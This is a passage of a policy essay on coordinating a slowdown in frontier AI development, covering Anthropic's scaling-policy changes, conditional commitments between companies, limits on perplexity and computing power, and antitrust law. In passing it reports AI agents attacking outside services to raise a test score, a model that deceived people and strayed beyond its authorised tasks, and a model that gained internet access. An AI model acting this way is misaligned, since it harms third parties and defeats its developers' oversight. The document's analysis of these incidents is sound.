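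Critics of possibilism object that if Procrastinate follows it and accepts, he will bring about the worst outcome. A friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Possibilists can also say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but that if he isn't going to write, he ought to decline.

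Critics of actualism object that it lets Procrastinate use his own laziness as an excuse. It also seems to give him duties he can't carry out together, since he ought to decline and also ought to accept and write the review. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review. If he did accept and write it, he would no longer have that reason to decline, so he would have done everything he ought to do.

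The two views give much the same practical advice to someone who knows he won't write the review, but they differ on whether declining is itself wrong.

Under possibilism, what an agent ought to do depends only on what it can do, and a company can't make its rivals' choices for them. Possibilism therefore doesn't imply that a company should do its part in a worldwide slowdown merely because that would be best if everyone joined in. The companies taken together resemble Procrastinate, since they could slow down and will not, but they are not a group agent. For a single company, its rivals' behaviour is a fact to plan around, except where it can change that behaviour.

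### A promise to stop

Actualists and possibilists can still disagree about a company's own future behaviour. Suppose a safety-minded company is deciding whether to build frontier models. It plans to stop if they become too dangerous. The figures here are invented:

| What the company does | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Builds, and stops when necessary | 15% |
| Stays out | 20% |
| Builds, and never stops | 24% |

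A possibilist would tell the company to build because it could then stop, while an actualist would first ask whether it would stop. If the probability that it would stop is *q*, building carries a risk of 24 − 9*q* percent, which is below 20% only when *q* is above about 44%. The company should be wary of its estimate of *q*, because by the time it needs to stop, it will have investors, customers and staff with shares.

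In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the promise had always had an escape clause. By the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

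Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It said that its tests often could not settle whether a model was dangerous. For example, its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. It also said that there was little political support in Washington for regulation. Finally, the strictest security standard that RAND describes, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is not currently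 achievable, so promising to meet anything like it could have meant pausing for years.

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, added a reason that outsiders could not easily have seen. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he described enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the danger thresholds, because admitting otherwise would have triggered a pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but a commitment to pause when danger is found discourages a company from looking for it.

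These reasons differ from Procrastinate's. If pausing alone would make the world less safe, it is not part of the best series of actions open to Anthropic, and a possibilist would agree that the company should not do it. But Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause for a significant time because of such a policy, which is much closer to Procrastinate admitting that he will never write the review. His prediction puts *q* near zero, and a company with *q* near zero should build frontier models only if building them without ever stopping is still safer than staying out.

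Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument for safety, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if it falls behind competitors who can all make such arguments themselves. (Such conditional commitments are easier to keep than a promise to pause alone, but they require a company to know what its rivals are doing.)

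Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep. They still expect the policy to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, then by Anthropic's own logic the company must push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders believed the company had broken its word, and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety commitments.

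### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Altman used a version of this argument before OpenAI existed. In a 2015 email to Musk, which came out years later in a lawsuit, he wrote that AI was almost certainly going to be developed and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start a company that they thought would be more careful. The argument needs three things to be true:

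- A rival would really take the company's place.
- The company is safer than that rival.
- The company's entry does not speed up the race by enough to cancel the benefit.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% if a company stays out of the AI race. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of finishing first, in which case the risk would be only 10%. The overall risk falls to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. But if the extra competition makes every developer hurry, and this adds more than three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, joining makes a catastrophe more likely.

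There is good evidence that rivals would take the place of a careful company that held back. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and Google and Amazon could use the chips they rent to Anthropic for their own models. Karnofsky also thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But these rivals are already building AI, so a careful company that enters adds one more competitor without keeping the others out. Entering helps only if the careful company finishes first or gets the others to behave better.

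The evidence that Anthropic is safer than its rivals is mixed. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund say that no other frontier developer publishes such a structured account of its reasons for proceeding, including for models it uses only internally. But they also note that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. If every developer believes it is more careful than its rivals, most of them must be wrong.

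On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety attacked the company's reputation with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called it "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers accused Anthropic of warning about AI improving itself while presenting this to investors as an advantage, of weakening its scaling policy, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week in *AISN #86*, ranging from AI safety researchers to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

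Such a wide coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond one camp. But its members disagree about whether AI should slow down at all, so the statement gives little idea of what the company should do instead. It also doesn't compare Anthropic's precautions with those of its rivals, and an unsafe company can still be safer than whoever would replace it. The statement accuses Anthropic of weakening its pledges "quietly", which seems unfair, since the company announced the February change and explained it at length. Williams and Freund do agree that Anthropic had let people think the old promise was firmer than it was.

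The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a careful entrant does not speed up the race. In both Gan's model and the Chicago model, each additional developer makes the others race harder. Anthropic also raised more than $81 billion by selling shares, and investors probably would not have put all of that money into other AI companies. But one more developer may change little when several are already racing. The argument is more convincing for a company already at the frontier than for one deciding whether to enter, because a company that leaves cannot undo the competition it has already caused.

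Even if the company's calculations are right, it may not be entitled to act on them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Rivals' failure to ask for consent is a poor excuse for imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

### The employee's version

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Williams thought that a theory which looks only at the outcome leaves out the important fact that George would be the one doing the work.

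An employee is more certain to be replaced than a company is, because the employer will advertise the job. When a researcher leaves a team that makes models more capable, the team therefore loses only the time it takes to hire a replacement and whatever the researcher would have done better than that person. The same reasoning applies to joining a safety team. Someone who says that quitting capability research would achieve nothing, because another person would do it, can't also claim full credit for their work in a safety job that another person would have taken. They can claim more of the credit if qualified people are scarce.

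An employee can also stay and object. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. These protections are useful only if the policy forbids what worries the employee, and the February version forbids less than the previous one.

### Spending a lead and dropping out

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways one actor can hold back alone. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead, which means slowing down and doing more safety work until its rivals have nearly caught up. Or it can drop out of the race, slowing down or stopping even though it will fall behind.

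A developer that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety without anyone else's agreement. It gives up its advantage but stays at the frontier. However, this gains only as much time as the lead allows, which may be a few months. The plan can also be an excuse for racing. If every developer hurries to build a lead to use for safety later, they may all reach the dangerous stage sooner and with hardly any lead to use.

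A developer that drops out can stay out as long as it likes, and doing so frees people and chips for safety research that everyone can use. Carlsmith gives several possible motives. The developer may think the risk of continuing is too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It may hope to reduce the pressure on others slightly, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. But the remaining developers are as dangerous as before, and the one that left has less influence over them. It may also lose access to the newest models, which some safety research needs.

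Karnofsky accepts that a company might one day be right to pause alone to warn others of the danger. He thinks this would probably fail at present, because a company that can't show that its models are dangerous would appear to be raising a false alarm. This suggests that a company should pause when it has evidence that outsiders can check, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, and should publish that evidence when it announces the pause.

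States can also use both forms of restraint. A government can slow all the companies in its territory at once, so none loses ground to a domestic rival, but foreign rivals may still gain ground. The United States could give up biological weapons because it still had nuclear ones, but a state that gave up frontier AI would have no obvious substitute. Slowing down while ahead, and giving up some of its lead, is therefore the more realistic option for a state.

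### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that acts alone can also be too bold. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which everyone means well and any member can, alone, take a step that affects them all. The member who takes it will usually be the one who most overestimates its benefits.

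Suppose five developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%. To lower the risk with five developers to 10%, each would have to reduce its chance of error to about 2%.

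A single developer can't do much about this. If one of the five resolved never to release such a model, the chance of a release would fall only from 41% to 34%. But if the five agreed to release a model only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance would fall below 1%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position move towards what the group would decide, even without a formal vote. A developer that is alone in thinking a release is safe should suspect that it is mistaken.

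Real developers use similar tests and sometimes the same outside evaluators, so they will often be right or wrong together. If all five relied entirely on one test with a 10% error rate, the chance of a release would be only 10%, but a vote would no longer help. They also all profit from releasing models, which probably makes each more likely to judge a dangerous one safe.

The unilateralist's curse can also stop good projects when any one actor can block them. If five suppliers were each essential to a safe and valuable project, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would stop it. A developer that pauses its own work does not stop the others, so a mistaken pause is usually much less harmful than a mistaken release.

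Employees also face the unilateralist's curse. If 500 people could leak a model's weights, and each independently had a 0.5% chance of wrongly deciding that a leak would benefit the world, there would be a 92% chance of a leak. An employee worried about a model should generally begin with steps that others can review or reverse, such as going to the board or a regulator.

### Whether rivals responded

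OpenAI paused training or withheld a model several times in 2026. In August, it halted some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reports that it then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the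 internet.

These decisions show that a leading developer will accept some delay without an agreement. They are weaker evidence that it would make a large sacrifice for everyone else's safety, because a model that escapes its developer's control or deceives its users is also bad for business. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

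The clearest response from a rival came on 12 September, between the two pauses, when Amodei called for a general slowdown. But he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason, so he may have been responding to the danger rather than to OpenAI's restraint. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps Amodei proposed: outside evaluators inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democracies, and cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible. A company acting alone could take only the first. The 14-day wait that Anthropic later offered is a small but real concession. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five weeks after OpenAI's second pause ended, which is too soon to show much.

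Rivals have copied less demanding measures. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so since. Anthropic's example may not be the only reason, because the British government was also asking developers for safety policies before its AI summit that November.

Williams and Freund fear that rivals will copy the February change too and weaken their own promises. OpenAI had already moved in that direction in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every developer has a clause like this, one careless release could loosen all their policies at once, even if each would have kept its safeguards as long as the others did.

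## Promises among AI companies to slow down together

A company that will not slow down alone can still make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to slow down if certain others do. Very small differences between the companies can determine whether a set of these promises leads to a slowdown.

Suppose that five companies each have a threshold, meaning the number of others that must slow down before this one will:

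| Company | Others needed, first case | Others needed, second case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

In the first case, A slows down regardless of what the others do. B slows down because A has, C slows down because A and B have, and so on until all five have slowed down. In the second case, B will slow down only if two others do, instead of one. A still slows down, but B and C each need two others and see only one, so no other company slows down.

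The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978, using the example of a crowd that might riot. An outsider who saw A slow down while the other four companies raced would probably think that the four cared little about safety, even though each was willing to slow down if the others did. If all five slowed down on the same day, none would want to speed up again, because each would see the other four going slowly.

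A contract that takes effect only once all five companies have signed can get them all to slow down. B risks nothing by signing, because if anyone refuses, B is free to carry on as before. A contract among only A, B and C would also work. B and C would each have the two others they need, and then D would join, followed by E.

The smaller contract is easier to complete because D and E can't delay it. But if E is in a prisoner's dilemma, it would most like to race while the others slow down, and the smaller contract lets it do so. If the contract needs E's signature, E has to choose between a slowdown by every company and a race among all of them except A, so it signs. E will still be tempted to cheat afterwards, so the contract also needs inspections and penalties.

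Public statements by AI companies are usually weaker than such a contract. Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same, and Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined. If two companies each say "we will slow down if you do", both can keep racing without breaking their word. They could avoid this by making each promise depend on the other company's commitment, as in "we will slow down from 1 March if you commit to the same by 1 February".

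### What the companies need to know about each other

C will slow down only if it expects two others to, so it has to know B's threshold and know that B knows A's. Private assurances may not be enough. The companies need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the thresholds, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A public announcement can create common knowledge at once.

The companies also need a promise precise enough that they would agree on whether someone had broken it, and a way to check. Otherwise the companies with high thresholds will stay out. Suppose each company is 90% likely to keep its promise, independently of the rest. D needs at least three of the other four to keep theirs, which has a 95% chance. E needs all four to do so, which has only a 66% chance.

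### Earlier pledges

AI companies had made joint promises before 2026, though none was a promise to slow down together. In July 2023, seven companies pledged to the White House that they would test models before release, protect the weights of unreleased models and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

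Some of those 11 may have good security that they keep quiet about, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise can't factor that in.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a pledge that came closer to a slowdown. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 defining the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. Several, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework by the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later, explaining that the first release was only experimental. Each company also chose its own definition of an intolerable risk, so outsiders could rarely show that anyone had broken the central promise.

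Many of the frameworks, including OpenAI's and the earlier versions of Anthropic's, also let a company relax its requirements if rivals don't match them. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. These clauses amount to very high thresholds, so one breach could release everybody. With the lower thresholds in the first case, the other four companies could keep their promises without E. But they would all give up if A did, because B depends on A, C depends on A and B, and so on. So the most important promise is the one made by the company that seems most committed, which is one reason why Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 worried people who had never expected much from its competitors.

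### The calls of July and September 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a better score on a security test. Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' petition to Washington, followed a week later. Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and wanted tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The warning had some basis in the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it.

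The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. About a quarter signed anonymously. The blogger Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, who direct research at those companies.

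None of the signatories promised to slow anything down, and they disagreed about what they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and he wanted companies to start designing the arrangements before the government got involved. Schulman's reason is the most convincing defence of a non-binding statement, because after 28 July each company knew that hundreds of people at its main rivals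 shared the worry, and knew that those rivals knew it too.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei argued that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

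Anthropic committed itself only to the first of his three steps, giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. The second step, common limits among companies in democracies, would need some government help because of competition law. The third step was cooperation with authoritarian governments, where compliance would be much harder to check.

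Altman endorsed the call and said that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, Berkowitz reported. Musk endorsed it with the words "Dario is right" but made no promise. Hassabis also agreed, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). President Trump pushed back against slowing down. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to the title of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

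The companies behaved rather like those in the first case of the example when they let in outside evaluators. Anthropic moved without waiting for anyone, OpenAI followed within hours, and the White House later recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry in a voluntary accord. But a company gives up less by letting evaluators in than by slowing down, so its threshold for letting them in is probably much lower.

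### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei compares evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators' main advantage is that they can watch a model before its release, when a company could otherwise race in secret.

A bank can't end its supervision by the state, but an AI company that invites evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave. A promise to slow down would be most at risk when the company had a reason to dismiss them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a partial remedy, which is to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Dismissing them all would be conspicuous. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier developer to accept such evaluators.

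Evaluators must also be free to tell the other parties about a breach. If they could report only to the company they were inspecting, its rivals would know no more than before.

By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the company had published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Other companies now have a specific example to match, though one company's figures aren't enough to tell whether the industry is slowing down.

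### How much the first steps slow AI down

Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research. Anthropic also delayed the start of one large training run by six weeks while its other research continued.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects. If developers kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay to the training run would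 delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

These estimates are smaller than the waits added together, presumably because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. Lifland still calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising.

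### Limits on perplexity

Waiting periods slow a company down after each model. Companies could also agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until their safety methods had improved. They would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity.

A language model first learns by predicting text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean a better model. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

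In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from this kind of prediction, and that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own results, although they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He also expects the main alignment checks to work less well by then, because models will be more aware of being tested. He would like developers to commit to stopping at a first limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning, and then to agree on the next limit. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman also backed limits that companies could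 pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

Perplexity has some advantages here. Companies can measure it before a model has learned to do anything useful, and it still separates good models from better ones when they all pass the usual tests. It also gives the same reading whether people or AI systems did the research.

The companies would have to agree quickly, though. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Developers would take about seven weeks at the new rate to reach a limit 0.02 below their present loss, compared with about 11 months at the old rate.

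Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. Kaplan also argues that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which does not affect loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, so a limit on loss might lead companies to build less predictable models.

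In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity and found that newer ones still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (the likely range is 35% to 75%). If the same is true of closed models, a capability index that would otherwise rise by ten points a year would still rise by about five under a limit on perplexity. It might rise faster, because companies that could no longer improve one stage of training would put more effort into the others.

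Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1 and 0.65, so only the second would have fallen below a limit of 0.7. An outside evaluator could solve this by measuring loss per character on a secret text. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is more serious, because a better measure of prediction would not remove it.

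Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants a complete system to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a measure. Both published figures that companies normally keep secret, and neither disputes that there should be limits.

### Limits on research

Another option is to limit the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company reduces this share from 66% to 20% and uses about half of its chips to serve customers. The limit would restrain training by reinforcement learning as well as by prediction. Each company would log every job its chips ran, and auditors would check the log. Dean and Larsen admit that companies could cheat a simple version of this system, but think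 additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

If AI companies promised to slow down together, someone would have to decide which work the promise covers. Teaching a model to find security flaws, for example, could make it both more useful to defenders and more dangerous. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) call a definition workable if restricting the work it covers slows progress, if it still does so when companies relabel their projects, and if it is simple enough for experts to agree on how to apply it. Counting everything a company does would pass all three tests, but it would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds AI up.

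A limit on computing power looks more robust than one on perplexity, since a company can't avoid it just by changing its training method. But it requires auditors to see far more of the company's business. A waiting period is simpler than either, because an evaluator mainly needs to know when a model was ready and when researchers began to use it. The companies could start with a waiting period while they debate the other limits.

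### Whether a few leaders could simply agree

In April 2026, before any of these calls, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked why coordinating a pause was supposed to be so difficult. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all warned that AI could be extremely dangerous, and all were rich, clever and well connected. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubted that a pause would fail if the four discussed it and decided they wanted one. She thought they could work out how to police it and win over the other people they needed. Those people include China's leader, but Grace asked whether anyone had established that he wouldn't talk, or that the four had nothing he wanted. In her view, they were not "bringing their A game" to the problem.

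Events since April support Grace to some extent. Within five months all four had publicly accepted that frontier AI development needed to be paced, and by December two of their companies were exchanging data about how to do it. This is much faster than general theories about arms races alone would lead one to expect.

The four leaders do not fully control their companies. Hassabis runs one division of Google, and Amodei now answers to public shareholders. The leaders of Meta and Moonshot were not among the four, and if the slowdown let those companies catch up, the pressure to end it would grow. The four may also define danger differently. Altman and Amodei both want limits, but so far neither has accepted one that would make his company lose its competitive position. By early December the companies still had no common limit.

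Grace has also argued for pausing early. Many people say they would support a pause later, when there will be more advanced models to study and the danger will be plainer. They worry that the public will tolerate only one pause, and that an unnecessary one would discredit the next. Grace replies that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment, because arranging a pause takes time. She argues that a first pause would make a second easier by showing that pausing is possible. It might also make the public more active, since she thinks people dislike AI but feel powerless to affect it. She adds that because nobody can tell how dangerous each new model is, waiting until everyone is sure would mean waiting too long.

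Practice at slowing down does not always make the next attempt easier. Governments learned a great deal from Covid restrictions, but so did the people who opposed them. If only a few companies pause early, they also use up their lead over the others and won't have it when models are more dangerous. If the followers pause too, nobody's lead shrinks, and the case for stopping early is much stronger. Short trials such as Anthropic's 14-day one avoid most of this dilemma, since companies get practice while giving up little of their lead.

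### Moats and cheap promises

Critics of the September calls suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Trent describes "the frontier" as a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". A limit on capability would protect the leaders poorly, because it would stop them first and let everyone else catch up. The suspicion is more plausible about rules that cost every developer the same amount, such as a duty to host teams of evaluators, which Anthropic can afford much more easily than a small competitor. Companies that agree to spend less on research could also all become more profitable, whether or not anyone is safer. The companies could answer part of the criticism by applying the rules only to the largest developers and letting outsiders check that the computing power they save goes to safety work.

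The other complaint is that the promises require no sacrifice from the companies. This is true of the July statement and Musk's three words, but OpenAI's decision to publish its loss figures and Anthropic's waiting period do involve small sacrifices.

Amodei thinks that competition can make companies more careful. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it needs no agreement between companies. It probably works well for practices that attract staff and cost little, but going slowly is expensive, and the researchers whom companies compete hardest to hire may prefer to work where the models are best.

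How much the companies must promise depends on how long safety work will take. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, China would catch up before the safety work was finished, even if American companies kept their promise perfectly. Lifland still wants them to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and to use the time to negotiate a slowdown that includes China.

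## Making coordination lawful and binding within one country

If the leading American companies promise each other to slow down, they may be breaking the law. US antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors and makes no exception for agreements about safety.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements to restrict output usually fall in this group, because customers pay more when sellers agree to produce less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause would look like such an agreement, since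 rival companies would be promising each other not to build or sell new models.

The companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would have to make a very similar argument.

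In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to treat one agreement to limit output as automatically illegal. American colleges had agreed to cap the number of football games they showed on television, and the Court weighed the plan's merits because a sports league can't exist without some agreement among its members. It still struck the plan down. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would find it harder to persuade a court to weigh the merits of their agreement.

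The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement among all the companies, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. The formal agreement carries the most legal risk.

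According to Felstead, the precise promises, checks and penalties that make a slowdown more likely to hold would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

Other kinds of safety cooperation carry less antitrust risk because they don't limit what anyone sells. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, and the exchange of safety methods. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators kept them from testing unreleased models, though they also had trade secrets to protect.

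Company lawyers are cautious even about sharing information on threats. One such threat is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which Chinese developers have done with American models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, telling Congress that because of antitrust law its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This caution is also a convenient excuse for companies that would rather not help their rivals, so it is hard to tell how much more they would share if the law were clear.

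### What would make it lawful

A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan. Getting a letter often takes months, and it doesn't bind customers or state governments, who can bring their own cases. General guidance from the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would be quicker to use but wouldn't bind them either. The two agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on new ones.

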